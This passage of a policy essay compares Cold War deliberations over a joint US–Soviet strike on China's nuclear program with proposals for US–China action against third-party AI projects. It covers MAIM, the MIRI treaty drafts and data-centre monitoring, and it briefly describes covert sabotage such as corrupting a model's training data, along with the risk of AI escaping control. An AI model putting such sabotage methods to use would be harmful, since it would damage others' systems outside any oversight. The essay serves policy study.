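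The log also mentions that Brezhnev accepted American terms, and the final agreement shows how far those terms were from joint action against China. An American commentary on the draft, released by the CIA, says the negotiators secured all the changes Washington had wanted to the earlier Soviet text. Every obligation between the two powers would also apply to third countries, and the renunciation of nuclear weapons would become a future goal that depended on acceptable international behaviour.

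Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War on 22 June 1973. An explanation of its articles published by CVCE (2003), a research archive on European history, describes the agreement as bilateral in form but multilateral in its obligations, because the two powers were to avoid using or threatening force against other countries as well as each other. Moscow had wanted an understanding that might isolate China, but an attack on China would have violated the agreement it signed.

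American officials remained suspicious of how Moscow would use the agreement. After the signing, Fred Iklé, then head of the arms control agency, sent Kissinger a list of recommended responses to Soviet activities. In the proposed message to Moscow, published by the State Department, Washington would have said that neither side should link the agreement to any third party or seek support for it at the United Nations without the other's consent. The officials evidently feared that Moscow would present a bilateral promise as a joint position.

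This is an imperfect test of the mistrust explanation. The early proposals did not name China or mention an attack on its nuclear plants. American relations improved with both Moscow and Beijing, which Nixon visited in February 1972, so American trust in Moscow may have risen along with American interest in protecting China. Much of what Dobrynin said about China survives only in Kissinger's notes, and Kissinger admits that they record far more Soviet concern about China than Dobrynin's own reports do.

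It is hard to see mistrust as the main reason the United States and the Soviet Union did not act together against China. They trusted each other enough, or could check on each other well enough, to limit the weapons on which their survival depended, but they became no more willing to take joint action against China.

### The case for mistrust

Someone who thinks mistrust was decisive could reply that it hid what the two governments really wanted. Khrushchev could not safely tell Harriman that he was afraid of China, because Harriman might tell others, so Khrushchev would have called the Chinese bomb unimportant whether or not he believed it. Both sides spoke vaguely enough to deny everything later, so they never discussed terms, and Kennedy's idea of giving up the MLF stayed inside the White House.

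A sounding may also have a hidden purpose, as Gerson argues the Soviet approaches of 1969 did. An official who received such a question could not tell whether the other side wanted an answer, wanted him to repeat the question to the Chinese, or wanted to be able to say he had not objected. Mistrust could therefore have ended these conversations before the two sides compared their interests.

Mistrust may well explain Khrushchev's failure to act in July 1963, when a hostile Chinese delegation was in Moscow, but it is a less convincing explanation for later years. In 1964 Dobrynin made remarks about Mao to Bundy even though a leak would have embarrassed Moscow. In May 1969 Dobrynin and Llewellyn Thompson exchanged information about Chinese missile sites. Officials who could talk this openly about China could have gone further if both governments had wanted to.

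The model also supports mistrust as an explanation, because even a small doubt may be enough to prevent action when a broken promise could lead to nuclear war. If Khrushchev had told Harriman that Soviet forces would stay out of an American attack, Kennedy might have decided that being 80 percent, or even 95 percent, sure of Khrushchev's word was not enough. But Khrushchev made no such promise, so Kennedy never had to make that decision.

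Robert Johnson's study of April 1964 also suggests that a Soviet promise to stand aside would not have been enough to justify an attack. Trust mattered to Johnson, who wanted clear signs beforehand that Moscow would stand aside. But many of the political drawbacks that led him to advise against an attack would have remained even if Moscow had kept the promise.

The hardest argument to answer is that mistrust caused US and Soviet interests to diverge. Nixon wanted a strong China because he did not trust the Soviet Union. Khrushchev hoped to win China back partly because he needed allies against the United States. If the two countries had been friends, neither would have needed China much, and they might have found it easy to agree on stopping its nuclear program.

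Much of this is true, but it uses a far broader meaning of mistrust. Nixon's advisers worried about how the Soviet Union would behave for years after it had defeated China. Moscow could not have eased that worry with a more credible promise about the attack itself. Even if it had given Nixon its target list and let American officers watch the bombers take off, he would still have faced a Soviet Union with less to fear on its eastern border.

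## What the episode implies for joint strikes on third-party AI projects

Most of the leading AI developers are now in the United States or China, and some researchers want these two countries to prevent anyone else from building AI that could escape human control. If either country tried to do this by force, it would want its rival's help, or at least its acquiescence, which Kennedy failed to get from Khrushchev for action against China's nuclear program. The target could be a state, a company or some other group outside the two countries' own AI programs.

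### What the proposals say

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers would sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects. A country that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate its rivals or lose control of the AI, so the rivals would disable the project first. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Its ladder of escalation runs from espionage through covert tampering and open cyberattacks to bombing data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

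MAIM is mainly a threat between rivals. Against terrorists and small hostile states, Hendrycks and colleagues mostly want governments to control the supply of chips and keep trained models from spreading. They also list "joint off-switches", which would let several countries disable a project together, as one thing that could make the standoff between rivals more stable.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that in the 1960s the United States "seriously pondered crippling the Chinese nuclear program", and cite this as evidence that leaders who fear a rising power may consider preventive attacks. The history supports that claim. But the passage does not mention the approaches to Moscow or the decision to let China test, so applying those parts of the episode to AI is inference. They also count against the prediction that states "will not sit by quietly", since Washington considered an attack and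 then let China test. The comparison is also imperfect because a few Chinese bombs could not have given Beijing the dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues expect from superintelligence.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) treat a similar standoff as one of four possible futures. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. In their "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, AI advances slowly because countries fear interference. This remains stable only if countries can monitor and damage one another's projects, so security must keep out terrorists but not foreign spies. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high and would prefer an internationally coordinated halt.

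A second MIRI paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to joint enforcement. It drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs using more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building.

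Against countries that stayed out, the coalition would begin with export controls and sanctions. If those failed, its members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Members would have to assist reasonable measures against outsiders, or at least not impede them. Kennedy had hoped to interest Khrushchev in much the same choice about China. Because the treaty would set these obligations publicly and in advance, nobody would have to fear a leak, but outsiders could fairly call it a condominium. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

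The American and Chinese governments have not come close to anything like a joint strike. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found much less cooperation between them than between the two countries' universities or companies. The main result of government cooperation by then was a November 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes of the official talks modest.

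A 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping led to plans for a new dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise both governments to use it to exchange technical practices and to avoid anything resembling arms control. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also thinks that, for now, whether each country gets better at AI safety matters more than whether they agree to do the same things. In 1963, McGeorge Bundy offered Dobrynin roughly the same kind of dialogue, an exchange of views.

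### A hypothetical sounding

Suppose a middle-sized state, which buys American chips and trades mostly with China, starts training a model that officials in Washington and Beijing both call dangerous. Over dinner, an American diplomat asks a Chinese diplomat whether their governments might stop the project together.

The United States and China might not be equally afraid of a third state's AI project at the same time. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the United States, and that the next closest country or company was probably a couple of years behind. Unless the two leaders had halted their own work, they would already have models at least as capable as the one they wanted to stop, so they would have to fear what that state might do with its model, or that it would be more careless than they were. Washington would probably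 reach that judgment first about a state hostile to the United States, and Beijing first about one that was helping Taiwan. In the 1960s, too, each superpower was most alarmed about China when the other was not.

Beijing might also need the third state. If the state let Chinese warships use its ports, China would lose a partner even if the attack went perfectly, much as Nixon would have lost a counterweight to Moscow if the Soviets had attacked China. Washington would have the same problem if the state hosted American bases. A state that neither power valued would be an easier target, but it would also have more trouble buying thousands of advanced chips.

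In 1963 the obvious concession to the Soviet Union was giving up the proposed NATO missile fleet. Today China might ask for looser American export controls on AI chips in return for its cooperation, or for less American support for Taiwan, which makes many of those chips. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the official talks. On Taiwan, American officials would tell their president what Rusk told Kennedy about the missile fleet, that the matter involved allies too deeply to trade away. Washington could also ask for something, perhaps that Beijing restrain an AI project in a country friendly to China.

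If news of the dinner got out, Beijing would probably suffer more than Washington. It has condemned American attacks on Iran, and in the 1960s it accused Washington and Moscow of trying to keep nuclear weapons to themselves. Developing countries whose support it wants would learn that it had discussed bombing one of them. Xi seems more secure at home than Khrushchev was in 1963, so he could probably survive the embarrassment. An American president would have to explain to Congress why he was planning military action with the country's main rival.

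Neither government could count on a long delay. Robert Johnson thought in 1964 that bombing would set China back four or five years at best. AI developers might recover faster, because they keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold each year. If this continued, a state that took four years to replace its data centre would need only about one eighty-first of the original computing power to reach the same capability. To make the delay last, the two powers would also have to keep chips out of the country and hold back research everywhere, including at home. The MIRI treaty would restrict research for this reason.

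The Chinese diplomat could therefore have good reasons to change the subject even if he trusted his host completely. He might be more willing to discuss a joint statement or a halt to chip sales, since Beijing could defend either in public and reverse it later.

### How AI projects differ from nuclear plants

A large data centre is easier to find than the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, and investigators can also trace chip sales and electricity use. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.

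Satellite photographs, however, would not show whether the chips in a building were training a new model or answering customers' questions. An analyst could mistake the building's purpose, as the Americans did at Baotou. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was breaking the rules. But a state that had agreed to inspections would already be cooperating, so the two powers would have less reason to bomb it.

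Data centres have already come under attack. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) recounts that on 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Cheap drones were enough to cause regional outages. Iran later threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion AI site in the Emirates, but did not carry out the threat.

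The attack also shows that it can be hard to tell whose project a data centre belongs to. Those buildings stood in an Arab state friendly to Washington, but an American company owned them. If someone were training a dangerous model there, Washington could pressure the company, while a Chinese attack would destroy American property. Governments may not treat a private company as a neutral third party. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. If the project belonged to an ally such as Japan or Britain, Washington would have far better ways to stop it than an air strike, and strong reasons not to help China carry one out.

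Sabotage is also easier to hide than the bomber fleet Kennedy would have needed. Hackers could corrupt a model's training data or damage its cooling system, and because training runs often go wrong anyway, the owners might not realise anyone had interfered. A country that could do this alone would have less need for a partner. But the victim might blame the wrong country, so even a covert attacker might want to warn its rival beforehand.

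Trained models are much harder to destroy than bombs. The uranium core of China's first bomb could be in only one place at a time, whereas a model is a set of numbers, called weights, that its owners can copy to other computers. They would still need plenty of chips to run a large model for many users, but an attack on the data centre where they trained it might come too late. The attackers would have to strike during training, and they might have only months to identify the project and agree on what to do.

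The third state might not have to start from nothing, because several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. China's lag of about six months in late 2025 is therefore also a rough guide to how far these open-weight models trailed the best American ones. Beijing could then worry, as Moscow did in 1963, about a program that its own country had helped advance. Washington could too, since OpenAI has also released open-weight models.

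AI development has no single event like a first nuclear test. In 1964 American officials could at least consider a joint warning to China not to explode a bomb, and everyone would have known if China ignored it. Scher and colleagues admit that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Their treaty would instead limit the number of calculations used to train a model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about four times as many as the treaty would allow. If training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit about fifteen months later. Washington and Beijing would have to keep lowering the limit or accept ever more capable models. They would also need inspectors to enforce it, because a training run releases nothing like the fallout that American aircraft collected after China's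 test.

### Moscow, Beijing and the strikes on Iran

The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a much larger campaign with Israel on 28 February 2026. Both times, Russia and China had to decide how to respond to an American attack on a country they had cultivated as a partner.

China and Russia objected to the June 2025 strikes on Iran, mostly in words. China's ambassador to the United Nations condemned the strikes and blamed Washington for "irresponsible behavior" (CNA 2025). A few days earlier, President Vladimir Putin had given evasive answers about Russian support for Iran. OSW (2025), a Warsaw research institute, thinks Moscow's condemnation was aimed mainly at developing countries, whose trade it depends on because of Western sanctions. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, withdrew a remark about nuclear proliferation after Trump publicly rebuked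 him for it. CNA takes this as a sign that Russia was trying not to antagonise Washington openly.

The attack of February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Russia called an emergency session of the Security Council but gave Iran no material military support, according to SCEEUS (2026), a Stockholm centre for research on Eastern Europe. *Why Are China and Russia Not Rushing to Help Iran?* (Gabuev and Umarov, 2026) explains why neither country did more. Russia needed its air defences and missiles for the war in Ukraine, and was still negotiating with Washington about that war. China had never promised to defend Iran, did valuable business with Iran's Arab neighbours, and was expecting Trump in Beijing.

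Gabuev and Umarov's account suggests that Washington can sometimes get a rival to stay out of a war without a promise, if the rival has more important business elsewhere. Robert Johnson had expected something similar of Khrushchev, who he thought would stay out of a limited attack on China without promising to. But unlike the rival in their account, Khrushchev had a treaty obligation to defend China.

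Even so, Russia did not fully acquiesce. It reportedly used its satellites to tell Iran where American troops, ships and aircraft were, according to The New Arab. Gabuev and Umarov write that, if this is true, Moscow may have been retaliating for Washington's years of intelligence help to Ukraine. By March, they had seen no evidence that China had given Iran comparable help.

Russian support for Iran seems to have grown as the war went on. In September Iran, Russia and China demanded guarantees against further attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran, Russia, China Demand Guarantees Against Further Attacks on Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2026). In October China's premier called the American and Israeli strikes "blatant aggression". Hilotin's *'Blatant aggression'* treats this as Chinese backing for Iran. In November an Iranian envoy went to Moscow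 to ask for S-400 air-defence missiles, according to Iran International's *Khamenei sent security chief to Moscow to seek S-400 air defenses* (2026). Chatham House's *The war is pushing Iran closer to Russia* (2026) finds that Tehran sees closer cooperation with Moscow as key to its survival.

On 2 December, *Russia Has Been Aiding Iran During the U.S. War* (International Business Times, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Russian engineers were helping Iran with an engine used in some intercontinental missiles. The engine might allow Iranian missiles to reach Europe.

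In the hypothetical case, China might stay inactive on the day of an attack without Washington asking it to, but Washington could not assume that it would stay inactive afterwards. The third state would be looking for a protector, and China could help it rebuild by supplying chips or engineers, or by letting it download another model. The strikes on Iran also support Johnson's warning that an attacker would have to decide whether to attack again. The second campaign began only about eight months after the first American bombing.

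Iran is only a partial guide to what would happen with AI. Russia did more for Iran than China did, but China would be the more important rival in AI. Neither government is known to have feared an Iranian bomb as much as both might fear an uncontrollable AI.

### Would a shared fear be strong enough?

Khrushchev could tell himself that China's weapons would be few and would not change the balance of power. A superintelligence that escaped its developers' control could endanger Beijing and Washington equally, wherever it was built. Scher and colleagues use this argument to support global enforcement, and they think leaders who understood the danger would find the political will to act. If they are right, the benefit of stopping a third party would be far larger than it would have been in 1963. In the threshold model, the harm from acting is 2 if the rival keeps its word and 12 if it does not.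 Raising the benefit from 4 to 10 therefore lowers the trust required from 80 percent to (12 − 10) / (12 − 2), or 20 percent.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a related argument about the two powers themselves. They argue that if a superintelligence could defeat any army, a state that lost control of it would be in as much danger as its enemies would. Both powers should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if each expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could resolve this mistrust, because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI.

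Some people in China express this fear. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a warning that AI could in the long term replace humankind and cause its extinction. But Kennedy also believed that Moscow shared his fear of a nuclear China, whereas Khrushchev told Harriman that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to stop. In July 2026 Trump still described AI as a race and said that whoever won it was "probably going to win, period", as quoted in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026).

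A shared fear of losing control of AI would also be a poor reason to act against a third party first. The most capable models are American and Chinese, so each power would have more to fear from its own projects and the other's than from those of a state two years behind. Katzke and Futerman's argument favours restraint between the two leaders, and would support joint action against others only after the leaders had restrained themselves, as the MIRI treaty would require. Bombing a third state while continuing their own race would remove a competitor but leave the main danger in place.

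The belief that AI could be so powerful also makes promises harder to trust. Patell and Guest study how the United States might convince its rivals that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. They find that a government with much to lose from breaking a promise today may see little to lose once it has gained overwhelming power, and that its leaders or their aims may have changed by then. Partners in a joint strike would face the same problem, because each would have to trust the other not to use the time gained to pull ahead. If the loss from acting with a rival that broke its word rose from 12 to 100 in the threshold model, each side would need to be about 92 percent sure that the other would keep its word, even with the larger benefit.

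Patell and Guest do not think the problem is hopeless. If rivals doubt that AI can bring such dominance, or expect to catch up, a modest increase in confidence might be enough to prevent a war. A serious accident could also frighten both governments at the same time, which no Chinese nuclear test ever did. They would probably want to inspect each other's data centres before considering strikes on a third party's.
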